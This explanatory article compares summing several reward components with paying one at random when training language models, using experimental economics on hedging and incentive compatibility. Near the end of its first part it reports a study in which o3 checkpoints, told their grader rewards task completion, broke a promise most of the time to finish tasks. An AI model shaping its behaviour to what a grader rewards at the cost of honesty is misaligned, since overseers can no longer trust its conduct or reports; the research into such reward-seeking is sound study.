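# Adding up reward components or paying one at random in AI training

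## The two payment rules and what hedging means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its actions. A scoring procedure gives each action a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The rule that assigns a probability to each action the system could take is called its policy. For a language model, an action is a response to a prompt, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over possible responses.

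Training needs one number per response, but designers usually care about several things. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem, an agent must land a spacecraft in the middle of a landing zone using as little fuel as possible. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists its reward components as points for landing, penalties for crashing and for firing the engines, and smaller terms for staying upright, slowing down and touching the ground with both legs. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, treats balancing several objectives as the default for general-purpose language models. It gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose training combined automatic checks of correctness, learned models of what makes a good answer, and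 a score for length.

Experimental economists face a similar problem when they pay volunteers for a series of decisions. If every decision earns money, a volunteer can hedge by using one decision to insure against a bad outcome in another, and economists can no longer tell what the volunteer prefers in each case. Many economists therefore pay for only one decision, chosen at random. A developer could similarly train a model on one randomly drawn reward component instead of the total. The question is whether the total gives a policy any reason to hedge and, if so, whether the random draw would remove it.

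### Adding up and drawing one

Suppose a response *y* receives K separate scores, r₁(y) to r_K(y). Under the sum rule its reward is

$$R_{\text{sum}}(y) = r_1(y) + r_2(y) + \dots + r_K(y).$$

A designer who cares more about some components gives them larger weights. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, includes any fixed weights in the components, as do the formulas here.

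Under the lottery rule the training software draws one component k, each with probability 1/K, and the reward is

$$R_{\text{lottery}}(y) = K \cdot r_k(y).$$

Multiplying the randomly drawn component by K gives every response the same average reward as the sum rule. Without this factor, the average reward would shrink to 1/K of the total, and a comparison of the two rules would mix up the effect of the draw with the effect of smaller rewards. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, made the same correction in a laboratory. They paid some volunteers for only one of two tasks, and adjusted the exchange rate between experimental currency and cash so that each task was worth as much on average as when both tasks were paid.

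A method similar to the lottery rule already exists for language models. Open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice often have no single right answer to check, so developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a second language model grade each criterion. The reward is usually the weighted fraction of criteria that the response satisfies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a variant that leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step. This variant keeps several reward components, while the lottery rule keeps only one, but the policy faces the same kind of uncertainty about which scores will count.

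### Three responses and what they earn

Suppose someone asks a model to explain a blood test, and the model can give one of three responses. Response A is a full page that covers everything, B is a single line, and C is a middling paragraph. One grader scores thoroughness (r₁) and another scores brevity (r₂), and neither scores C highly. With two components, K is 2, so the lottery rule doubles whichever score it draws.

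| Response | Scores (r₁, r₂) | Sum rule | Lottery, r₁ drawn | Lottery, r₂ drawn | Lottery, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two average columns agree, as they must, but the spread differs. Each response earns a fixed reward under the sum rule, but under the lottery rule A and B each earn either 2 or 0 at random, while C still always earns 0.8.

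C scores (0.4, 0.4), so its total of 0.8 is lower than that of either A or B. It is also worse than a mixture of them, since a policy that writes A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 with each grader. So if training produces a policy that writes C, something other than average reward has caused this. That conclusion would not follow if C scored (0.6, 0.6), because its total of 1.2 would be the highest available and C would be the best answer by the designer's own measure.

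One candidate is the algorithm itself. Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and it dispenses with the second network that older methods trained to predict how much reward to expect. The policy instead writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares them with one another. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the comparison as

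$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where R_i is the reward of response i and A_i is its advantage. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It also caps how much any one update can gain by changing a response's probability, and penalises drift from a reference model. With several components the usual practice, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO*, is to add them first and apply the formula to the totals.

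In a group that contains A, B and C once each, the totals are 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of about 0.93 and a standard deviation of about 0.115 (dividing by G − 1). A and B each get an advantage of 0.58 and C gets −1.15, so this update favours the extremes over the compromise. Multiplying all three totals by ten would leave the advantages unchanged, since the standard deviation would also grow tenfold. Group-normalised training thus discards the overall scale of reward, including the factor K in the lottery rule. Any argument that equal average rewards lead to equal training has to account for the fact that the advantage is no longer a linear function of reward.

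### Expected utility and risk aversion

Whether an agent would ever choose C on purpose depends on how it values gambles. Expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, gives each prize x a utility u(x) and values a gamble by averaging the utilities, weighted by probability: Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ). This value is linear in the probabilities even when u is curved. The linearity depends on the independence axiom, which holds that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same. Economists disagree about how far real agents obey this axiom. *Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) distinguishes people who isolate, taking each decision on its own, from people who integrate, treating all their decisions as one big problem. When an experimenter pays for every decision, a risk-averse person can choose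 differently depending on whether they isolate or integrate, but when the experimenter pays for one at random, an expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices either way.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse agent has a utility function that flattens as rewards grow, so the step from 0 to 1 is worth more than the step from 1 to 2. For example, an agent with u(x) = √x values response A under the lottery rule at ½√2 + ½√0, or about 0.71, which is as good as a certain reward of 0.5. C's certain 0.8 has a utility of about 0.89, so the agent writes C. Under the sum rule, A and B each give a certain 1 and C gives a certain 0.8, so the same agent writes A or B. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average, avoids C under both rules.

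### Three kinds of hedging

In the broad sense, hedging means choosing differently on one task or component because of the reward for another. It covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and a random draw affects them differently.

Diversification is the kind of hedging that worries economists. Say the square-root agent faces two decisions about the same coin. In each, it can take a sure 4 or a bet that pays 10 or nothing. The first bet wins on heads and the second on tails. When facing either decision alone, the agent takes the 4. If both decisions pay, however, the two bets together yield 10 for certain while the two safe options yield 8, so it takes both bets and appears to seek risk. Paying for one decision at random, at double stakes, removes this hedge. The two bets now give an even chance of 20 or nothing, so the agent takes the safe options, as it does when facing either decision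 alone.

Blanco and colleagues studied a less transparent version of this. Each volunteer played a game in which cooperating earned 14 units if the partner also cooperated and 7 if not, while refusing earned a guaranteed 10. The volunteer also earned up to 15 units for guessing how many of the others would cooperate. A risk-averse volunteer who expected others to cooperate could cooperate but report a low guess, which would earn money in just those cases where cooperating had gone badly. The 2008 experiment found no sign that people did this, but the later published version, *Belief elicitation in experiments*, reports that many volunteers do hedge when the opportunity is easy to see and the incentive is strong.

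Response C is the compromise. It is like an essay by a student who doesn't know which of two examiners will mark it, and so writes something both will find tolerable and neither will admire. That uncertainty makes the safe middle attractive. The student has no second task to offset the first and can only change the essay itself. Under the sum rule, both examiners mark the essay and their marks are added, so there is no such uncertainty.

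The remaining kind of hedging is sacrifice, which means giving up one component to secure another. It can occur without risk or risk aversion. Suppose a medical rubric has one critical criterion, a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, with weight 3, and three easy criteria about clear language and layout, with weight 1 each. A response that omits the warning but satisfies the easy criteria scores 3 out of 6, the same as a response that gives the warning and fails everything else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general property of weighted sums, in which easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. Raising the weight on the important component helps less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. Economists would probably call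 this a trade-off and keep the word "hedging" for risk. Sacrifice is included here because many developers fear it when they add rewards up, and because a lottery that preserves average rewards does not change the average reward for sacrifice.

### Separable and coupled choices

The draw removes hedging from the coin example but introduces it into the blood-test menu. The agent has the same square-root utility in both, so the difference must come from the choices it is offered.

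With the coin, the choices are separable because each payment depends on its own decision. The agent can change its answer about heads without changing its answer about tails. The choices on the menu are coupled, since a single response determines both scores. If the agent could take its thoroughness score from A and its brevity score from B, it would have (1, 1), a certain reward of 2 under either rule, and would have no reason to choose C.

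Effort can also link choices. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker with two tasks, where more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. The worker knows which task is easier and, under a transparent linear pay scheme, concentrates on it too much. If the employer randomises which task earns the higher rate, a risk-averse worker spreads effort more evenly as insurance. This benefits the employer in their model, who wants balance. The same mechanism leads to C, where balance is a loss, so whether a hedge is harmful depends on what the designer values.

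Language-model training contains both structures, often in the same run. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model learns to call external software tools. A format score checks that the output has the required fields in the right order, and a correctness score compares the tool names and parameters with the correct ones. The model can usually fix the format without changing which tool it calls, so the two components are close to separable. In their mathematics experiment, the components are accuracy and a limit on length, which conflict in every response because reasoning takes words.

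### When the draw happens

If the draw happens before the agent acts and the agent sees the result, it knows which quality will be rewarded. Any agent then writes A when thoroughness counts and B when brevity counts, earning 2 either way. No agent compromises, but the policy learns to neglect whichever quality wasn't drawn.

Baillon and colleagues tested the other two timings in an experiment. In one treatment, a volunteer rolled a die before anyone chose and sealed the selected problems in envelopes. Each participant took an envelope, made all the choices, and only then opened it. In the other treatment, the die roll came last, after the participants had chosen and the coloured chips that settled their bets were drawn. Someone who follows expected utility theory has no reason to behave differently in the two treatments, because they have the same information when they choose. The experimenters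 varied the order because it may matter to people who dislike unknown odds. Ederer and colleagues also consider variants of their scheme that differ in how firmly the employer commits to the randomisation in advance, and conclude that all of them encourage balance in much the same way.

For a language model, the practical distinction is whether the draw appears in the prompt. *Rubric Dropout* applies its draw when the software computes the reward, so the draw changes the score but not the prompt. *Rubric Dropout* also scores all the responses to a prompt on the same random selection of criteria, which has no counterpart in the laboratory. If each response had its own draw, two identical copies of A could receive 2 and 0, and GRPO would treat the gap as a difference in quality.

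### Two senses of incentive

Saying that a payment rule gives a policy "an incentive to hedge" can mean either that the training algorithm makes hedged responses more probable, or that the trained model has come to care about reward or a grader's approval and hedges to get it. The two meanings hardly differ in laboratory experiments with human volunteers, because the volunteers already want money.

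Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues for keeping them separate in machine learning. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may develop habits of noticing and binning it, but no interest in the reward. Such a policy could learn to write C if the updates happened to favour C, but nothing inside it would be risk-averse or risk-neutral. The square-root agent in the earlier examples may also be a poor model of anything that training produces.

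The second sense matters in practice, though, because some models do act on beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of the same version on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about the grader, then put each copy in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so further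 training in the original run seems to strengthen the tendency. But the documents described a grader with known preferences, so these results don't show how a model would act if it were unsure which of two graders would count, as it would be under the lottery rule.

### Four answers

The argument for the draw comes from economics. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that paying for one random problem is essentially the only scheme that guarantees truthful choices, provided that people prefer a gamble whenever it gives them something better in some outcome of the draw and nothing worse in any other. One objection is that the choice of rule makes no difference, because the two rules have the same average reward and reinforcement learning maximises the average. A stronger objection, based on the work of Ederer and colleagues, is that a hidden draw creates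 hedging where the sum had none, because a risk-averse agent with coupled choices will insure itself by writing something like C. A third objection is that both rules are wrong to treat components as interchangeable, and that gating would be better. Under gating, a secondary component such as brevity earns credit only once the primary one, such as correctness, has reached a set threshold.

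## The case for paying one at random

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage described a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. An observer could try to learn this ranking by offering him the swim or the shower, then the shower or the beer, and giving him what he picks each time. But once he has the swim, the second choice is between adding a shower and adding a beer. He may well take the beer, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he prefers beer to showers. Healy (2026) retells the story in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, along with a remedy that Savage credited to his mentor W. Allen Wallis. The man ranks all three options, the observer draws two at random, and the man gets whichever he ranked higher. Because he receives only one reward, no other reward can change how much he values it.

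Economists adopted random payment, but it never became standard. Healy counts 59 experiments in leading journals as of 2011, of which 27 had only one task. Of the other 32, 18 paid for every task, 8 paid for one task chosen at random, and 4 paid for several chosen at random. At that time, nobody had worked out exactly what preferences people must have for random payment to produce honest choices. Many economists believed that those preferences had to satisfy all of expected utility theory.

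### What the theorem assumes

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy answered the question in 2018 with an abstract model of an experiment. The prizes form a finite set X and can be sums of money, goods or gambles. The experimenter presents k decision problems, D₁ to D_k, each a menu of prizes from X. The subject ranks the prizes in X from best to worst and answers with a message m = (m₁, …, m_k) that names one choice from each menu. A payment rule φ then turns the message into a payment.

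When the payment depends on a die, each outcome of the die is a state ω in the model, and φ(m)(ω) is the prize that message m earns in that state. A ranking of single prizes isn't enough to determine how the subject ranks such payments. For example, two people who both prefer $2 to $1 can have different attitudes to a coin flip between them. The model therefore includes a second ranking, over whole payments, which must agree with the first whenever the die doesn't affect the prize.

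Let m* be the truthful message, which names the subject's favourite in every menu. A payment rule φ is incentive compatible if, for every ranking of prizes and every permitted ranking of payments, the subject likes φ(m*) at least as much as the payment from any other message, and strictly more than the payment from any message that misreports a favourite. The second preference must be strict because economists want to infer preferences from choices, and a subject who is indifferent between telling the truth and lying might do either.

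If the model permits every ranking of payments, no rule is incentive compatible once there are two or more problems. Azrieli and colleagues therefore add one restriction, statewise monotonicity. For any two payments f and g,

$$f(\omega) \succsim g(\omega)\ \text{for every state } \omega \;\Rightarrow\; f \succsim^{*} g,$$

and the preference for f is strict if f gives a strictly better prize in at least one state. Here ≿ ranks prizes and ≿* ranks payments. Suppose two tickets pay the same on five faces of a die, and on the sixth one pays $25 and the other $24. Monotonicity requires only that the subject prefer the ticket with the $25. It does not require any particular attitude to risk, and the subject need not hold precise probabilities, so long as every face seems possible. On paper this is much weaker than expected utility, although economists dispute how much weaker it is in practice,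 because together with a common assumption about two-stage gambles it implies the independence axiom.

### Why the draw makes honesty the best policy

A subject faces three menus, and a die roll determines which one counts. The subject's true favourites are x₁, x₂ and x₃, while y₂ and y₃ are inferior items.

| Message | Menu 1 drawn | Menu 2 drawn | Menu 3 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
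| Lie about menu 2 | x₁ | y₂ | x₃ |
| Lie about menus 2 and 3 | x₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

A lie about menu 2 changes the prize only in the state where menu 2 is drawn, and there it replaces the subject's favourite with something worse. Lies about other menus do the same in their own states. Telling the truth therefore gives a prize at least as good in every state and better in some, so by monotonicity the subject prefers it. This is enough to prove that paying for one random problem works. The proof needs no theory of how people weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another, because lying never produces a gain.

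Showing that essentially no other rule works takes a few more steps. Suppose that under some rule a lie earned a better prize than the truth when the die shows 4. A subject who was almost certain of a 4 would tell that lie. This subject still satisfies monotonicity, so the rule has to work for them, and it fails. So in every state, the truthful message must earn the best prize that any message could earn in that state.

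The experimenter, however, knows only the k choices. To pay the best available prize in a state, the experimenter must know the subject's favourite among all the prizes payable there. If the menus do not overlap, the experimenter learns the subject's favourite in each menu but not how prizes from different menus compare. Each state must therefore pay either the subject's choice from one menu or a fixed prize that does not depend on the choices. Since every lie must leave the subject worse off, the choice from each menu must also be paid in at least one state. The only scheme that meets these conditions is to pay one choice at random, perhaps with an added chance of a fixed prize, such as $10.

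When menus overlap, the experimenter has slightly more freedom in what to pay. Choices from {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z} normally reveal the subject's favourite of the three, and the experimenter may pay that inferred favourite in some states. Healy lists only one experiment that has done this. The uniqueness result also assumes that the subject is never indifferent between two prizes.

### When paying for everything also works

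If the experimenter pays for every decision, the subject receives a bundle, and honesty depends on how the subject ranks bundles. Azrieli and colleagues call the condition they need "no complementarities at the top". If x₁ to x_k are the favourites in their menus, then

$$\{x_1, \dots, x_k\} \succ^{*} \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}$$

for every other bundle made by taking one item from each menu. Under this condition paying for everything is incentive compatible, and if the experimenter is willing to assume nothing else about the subject, it is essentially the only rule that is.

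The condition nearly restates incentive compatibility as a fact about tastes, so it is mainly useful for showing what can go wrong. The hot man violates it if he would rather follow his swim with a beer than with a shower. In Healy's example with money, a subject first divides $100 with a stranger, then makes five choices between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Someone who has just kept $90 may care less about losing a dollar or two, which is a wealth effect. Five risky lotteries held together are also less risky, relative to their total, than one alone, which is a portfolio effect. Either effect makes the subject look more willing to take risks than in a single isolated choice.

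### Two opposite gambles

A scaled-down version of the earlier coin example shows both effects, as well as the stronger one that economists call hedging. In each of two tasks, the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a coin flip that gives 1 or 0. The two coin flips always come out opposite, so exactly one gives 1. The agent's utility is the square root of the total reward it receives.

When the agent faces only one task, it takes the sure payment, because that has an expected utility of √0.4 ≈ 0.632, while the gamble has ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5. With both tasks, the lottery rule draws one at random and doubles its payment.

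| Choices | Pay under the sum | Utility | Pay under the lottery | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure payments | 0.8 | 0.894 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| One of each | 0.4 or 1.4 | 0.908 | 0.8 half the time, otherwise 2 or 0 | 0.801 |
| Two gambles | 1 | 1 | 2 or 0 | 0.707 |

As in the coin example, the agent takes both gambles when the rewards are added up, but when one is paid at random, it chooses as it would if it faced each choice alone. A risk-neutral agent would also take both gambles when the rewards are added up, because each gamble averages 0.5 and the sure payment is 0.4. In that case, an observer could not tell the two agents apart.

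The middle row shows that the sum distorts choices even when the coin-flips are independent. Two gambles then pay 2 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for a utility of about 0.854, which is worse than two sure payments. But the best option is one sure payment and one gamble, which gives 0.908. The sure 0.4 from one task softens the effect of losing the other, so the agent takes a risk it would refuse if that task were the only one. Opposite outcomes make the distortion larger, but any curved utility over total pay can produce some. Under the lottery rule, the correlation between tasks has no effect on the agent because only one task ever pays.

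Doubling the prizes can change an agent's choices. The theorem guarantees honest choices among the prizes actually on offer, which are now 0.8 or a coin-flip for 2 or 0. The square-root agent ranks these as it ranked 0.4 against a coin-flip for 1 or 0, because multiplying every prize by a constant never changes its choices, a property economists call constant relative risk aversion. But an agent that grows relatively more cautious as stakes rise could report its preferences honestly under the lottery and still choose differently than it would at the original stakes.

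### How often people hedge

The argument would matter little if people ignored opportunities to hedge, as they seemed to do in the cooperation game described earlier. If people had hedged, Blanco and colleagues would have seen more cooperation, and lower guesses among the cooperators, when both tasks paid than when a random draw picked one. Of the 30 students in each condition, 16 cooperated when both tasks paid and 17 when one was drawn. The cooperators guessed on average that 6.13 of the nine other people in the room would cooperate in the first condition and 6.18 in the second. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards. However, they had little reason to hedge, because with the degree of risk aversion that experiments usually find, hedging was worthwhile only for a narrow range of beliefs about the others.

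For a harder test, the experimenters designed a game that made the hedge as obvious as possible. Two players each choose X or Y. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. If they differ, the one who chose X gets 16 units and the one who chose Y gets 14. Each player also guesses what the other will choose and says how confident they are, and a confident, correct guess earns 15. A player can hedge by choosing X and confidently guessing that the other will choose X too, because the guess earns units if the other chooses X and the choice earns units if the other chooses Y.

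| Own play and guess | Other plays X | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Play X, guess X | 0 + 15 = 15 | 16 + 0 = 16 |
| Play Y, guess X | 14 + 15 = 29 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Among volunteers paid for both tasks, 13 of 40 (32.5%) played one letter and confidently guessed that the other player would play the same one. Among those paid for one task picked at random, 12 of 74 (16%) did so. The difference is borderline significant (p = 0.058 and 0.048 on two versions of the test). The written answers give clearer evidence. Of the 40 volunteers paid for both tasks, 15 explained this hedge in their own words, and 11 of those also used it. Of the other 74, two explained it and neither used it. One volunteer described the guess as "a kind of insurance of the decision task" but declined it for a chance at more money.

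Other volunteers declined to hedge because they thought the hedge was so obvious that most people would choose X, so they played Y and guessed X to collect 29. The opportunity to hedge still changed what they did and what they believed, so counting only the people who hedge understates the effect of paying for both tasks.

The draw also didn't remove every choice that looks like a hedge. Blanco and colleagues suspected that some volunteers had misunderstood the payment, so they told one group explicitly that a good result in one task could not make up for a bad one in the other. The warning made no difference. In that group, 8 of 48 chose the hedging pair, compared with 4 of 26 without the warning. Most of these people seem to have been guessing, in a game where the other player is hard to predict. But four volunteers in these groups explained that they wanted to be right in exactly one task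 so that they would have a known 50% chance of winning. The experimenters attribute this to a dislike of unknown odds.

People may also miss a hedge when a simpler option is available. Another version of the guessing task offered 28 volunteers a safe option. Many took it, and hedging almost disappeared, even though a risk-averse person would have done better to hedge. A standard utility function therefore predicts where hedging is worthwhile more reliably than where people will hedge.

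### Hedging with a stated probability

Armantier and Treich (2010) show in *Eliciting Beliefs* that hedging can erase all the information in a report. They consider someone who reports a probability q for an event and earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. This quadratic scoring rule is "proper", meaning that a risk-neutral person earns the most on average by reporting their true belief p. The person can also bet on the event, and each unit staked brings a profit of k if the event happens and is lost if it does not.

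Write u′₁ for the value of a little extra money if the event happens, and u′₀ for its value if it does not. A person who bets part of the available money has adjusted the bet until a slightly larger one would neither help nor hurt:

$$p\,k\,u'_1 = (1-p)\,u'_0.$$

The same must be true of a slightly higher report:

$$p\,(1-q)\,u'_1 = (1-p)\,q\,u'_0.$$

Dividing one condition by the other cancels p, u′₁ and u′₀ and leaves k/(1 − q) = 1/q, so q = 1/(1 + k). If a winning bet returns four times the stake, k is 3, and a risk-averse person reports 25% across a range of beliefs. The person's belief affects how much they bet, while the report only moves money between the two outcomes.

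To see how closely people follow this, Armantier and Treich ran an experiment with 301 current and former students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each participant gave reports on 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, so the experimenters knew every true probability. At the end, they paid everyone for one event drawn at random, which kept participants from hedging one event against another. Participants in two of the seven groups also received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it, at a return of two or four times the stake. Their payment depended on both their bet and their report on the drawn event.

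These participants bet heavily on likely events but reported lower probabilities for them than the control group did. Their reports were lowest with the fourfold bet. The theory predicted the direction of these effects but not their size, as participants took only partial advantage of the hedge. With the fourfold bet, reports should have matched the true probability at 25%, but they matched it at a little over 40%, and participants staked some money even on very unlikely events.

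Another group in the same experiment could earn ten times as much as the control group, up to 40,000 francs, slightly more than a graduate's monthly starting salary. Their reports moved closer to 50%, which is the safe report under this scoring rule because it pays the same whether or not the event happens. Their relative risk aversion therefore rose with the stakes, unlike the square-root agent's. A lottery rule that draws one of ten tasks and multiplies its reward by K = 10 raises the stakes of each choice just as much. For people like these, it could remove hedging but also make them more cautious.

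### Comparing the two ways of paying

Direct comparisons are hard to interpret when the groups see different menus. Suppose one group chooses only between $4 and an even chance of $10, while a second group also chooses between $3 and an even chance of $12 and knows that a draw will decide which choice pays. If the groups differ on the first choice, the draw may have caused the difference, or seeing the second menu may have changed how people judged the first. Healy concludes that a proper test has to show everyone the same menus and vary only the payment, with a control group that sees both menus and knows that only the first will pay.

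The coordination game of Blanco and colleagues meets half of this standard. All its volunteers saw the same two tasks, so the fall from 32.5% to 16% can be attributed to how they were paid. But no group knew in advance that a particular task would pay, so the experiment cannot show whether the remaining 16% is how people would play without any draw. It is therefore stronger evidence that a draw reduces hedging than that a draw produces the isolated choice.

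Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016) reviewed the wider literature in *Experimental Methods: Pay One or Pay All* and concluded that paying for a subset of decisions is at least as effective as paying for all of them. Armantier and Treich, however, thought that random payment was promising but that its effectiveness in practice was mostly unproven. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, warns that complicated incentive schemes can confuse participants and work less well than simply asking a question without payment.

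### What a policy in training would need

Healy points out that economists running experiments do not much care which prizes they hand out, because they aim to observe preferences that subjects already have. Developers care about the behaviour itself and use reward to create it. In training, incentive compatibility would mean that the policy treats each component as it would if that component were the only one. This is attractive for a formatting score that depends on a separate part of the output, but much less so for brevity, since a policy trained on brevity alone would write almost nothing.

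The proof also assumes that choices are separable, so that a lie about menu 2 doesn't change the other columns. The three blood-test responses from earlier form a single menu, and none of them does at least as well as the others on every score the draw could pick. Monotonicity therefore cannot rank them, and the theorem gives no guarantee about what the agent will write. It also gives no guarantee when effort spent on one component leaves less for the others.

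Some training tasks do have the right structure. Suppose a model answers a question and then states a probability q that its answer is correct. One component pays 1 for a correct answer, and the other applies the quadratic rule to q. The model can change q without touching the answer, but both payments depend on whether the answer is right, much as both payments in the coordination game depend on the other player. A policy that behaved like the square-root agent and was 70% sure of its answer would choose q under the sum rule to maximise

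$$0.7\sqrt{1 + 1-(1-q)^2} \;+\; 0.3\sqrt{1-q^2}.$$

When the components are added, the best report is about 0.58, because understating its confidence gives the policy a higher reward when its answer is wrong. Under the lottery rule, the first component no longer affects the choice of q, and the best report rises to about 0.65, the same as if the quadratic rule were the only reward. This is still 0.05 below the 0.70 that a risk-neutral policy would report under both rules, because the random draw does not remove the risk within the scoring rule.

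The argument also needs a policy that is averse to risk in reward, or a training algorithm that produces the same behaviour. Otherwise, the policy has no reason to hedge when the components are added up, and there is no hedging for the random draw to prevent. The policy must also treat each prompt separately. Participants in Ouagadougou gave 30 reports and received one payment, whereas training software using the lottery rule makes a new draw and gives a reward for every prompt. If a policy cared about its total reward over many prompts, it could hedge again, by using one prompt to offset the risk on another.

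## The case that the two rules are equivalent

Economists pay for one random decision because volunteers bring their own preferences, which may not be linear in money. On the usual account, a reinforcement learning algorithm has no such prior preferences and optimizes only average reward, which the factor K makes equal under the two rules. If that is right, drawing one component at random removes no hedging and only makes training noisier.

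### The same average for every policy

GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, write the standard objective for a model that gives one response per prompt as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where x is a prompt and y is a response from the policy π. The lottery rule adds one more source of chance, the component k. For a fixed response, averaging over k gives

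$$\mathbb{E}_k[K\, r_k(y)] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\, K\, r_k(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y) = R_{\text{sum}}(y).$$

This holds for each response, so it also holds for any mixture of responses. Every policy therefore has the same J under both rules, so both rules give the same ranking of policies, including the same best policy.

This result is old in other settings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves that when an agent is unsure which reward function is correct, a policy maximises expected return under this uncertainty if and only if it maximises return under the mean reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes taking the expectation as effectively the first step whenever rewards are random, so optimal behaviour gives no information about a reward distribution beyond its mean.

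The nearest precedent for the lottery rule is in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games* (2023), where the experimenters delivered a reward only with probability p and divided each delivered reward by p. The paper proves that this leaves the value of every action, and therefore the optimal policy, unchanged. The lottery rule does the same to each component, with p = 1/K. Because it delivers exactly one component each time, the components' rewards depend on each other, but the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are dependent.

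The two rules also give the same average reward in tasks with many steps. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the expected future reward from an action is the weighted sum of the expected future rewards for each component. The averages match whether the software draws a component once per episode or at every step, but the amount of noise differs. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each scoring (0.1, 0). One draw for the whole episode gives a total reward of 2 or 0, with a variance of 1. Ten separate draws give 0.2 or 0 at each step, and the variance of the total falls to 0.1.

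### The same average update

Two objectives can agree while an algorithm approaches them differently, so the equality has to reach the updates too. REINFORCE, the prototype of the algorithms that train language models, moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The update multiplies the reward by the change in θ that would make response y more likely. Replacing the total reward with K·r_k, where k is drawn uniformly from the K components, leaves the expected update the same because K·r_k averages to the total.

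Suppose a policy writes response A or response C from the blood-test menu, each half the time, and raising its single parameter makes A more likely. With the usual logistic form, the second factor is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for C. Most implementations also subtract a baseline from the reward, which reduces noise without changing the expected update. The baseline here is the average reward, 0.9.

| Response | Component drawn | Probability | Reward minus baseline | Update |
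|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r₁ | 1/4 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| A | r₂ | 1/4 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| C | either | 1/2 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

These updates average 0.05. Under the sum rule, A earns 1 and C earns 0.8, and the update is 0.05 whichever response the policy writes. Both rules move the policy toward A at the same average rate, but the lottery rule moves it away from A a quarter of the time.

### The price of the noise

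For a fixed response, the variance that the draw adds is the average of the squared payment minus the square of the average payment:

$$\text{Var}_k[K\, r_k(y)] = K \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y)^2 - \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y)\right)^2.$$

Response A scores (1, 0), so the variance of its reward under the lottery rule is 2 × 1 − 1² = 1. B has the same variance, and C, which scores (0.4, 0.4), has none. The variance is zero only when all the components are equal, and it grows when they conflict. A response scoring (1, −1) has a total of 0, but the lottery rule gives it a reward of 2 or −2, for a variance of 4. Long rubrics make the variance larger. If a response meets five of ten equally weighted criteria, its total is 5, but drawing a single criterion gives it a reward of 10 or 0, so the standard deviation is as large as the total.

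In the example with A and C, the update under the lottery rule has a variance of 0.125, or a standard deviation of about 0.35, seven times the average update of 0.05. Averaging over N responses with separate draws divides the variance by N, so it takes 50 responses to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the average update, and 200 to reduce it to half that. Under the sum rule one response is enough, but this case is unusual because the baseline removes all the other noise.

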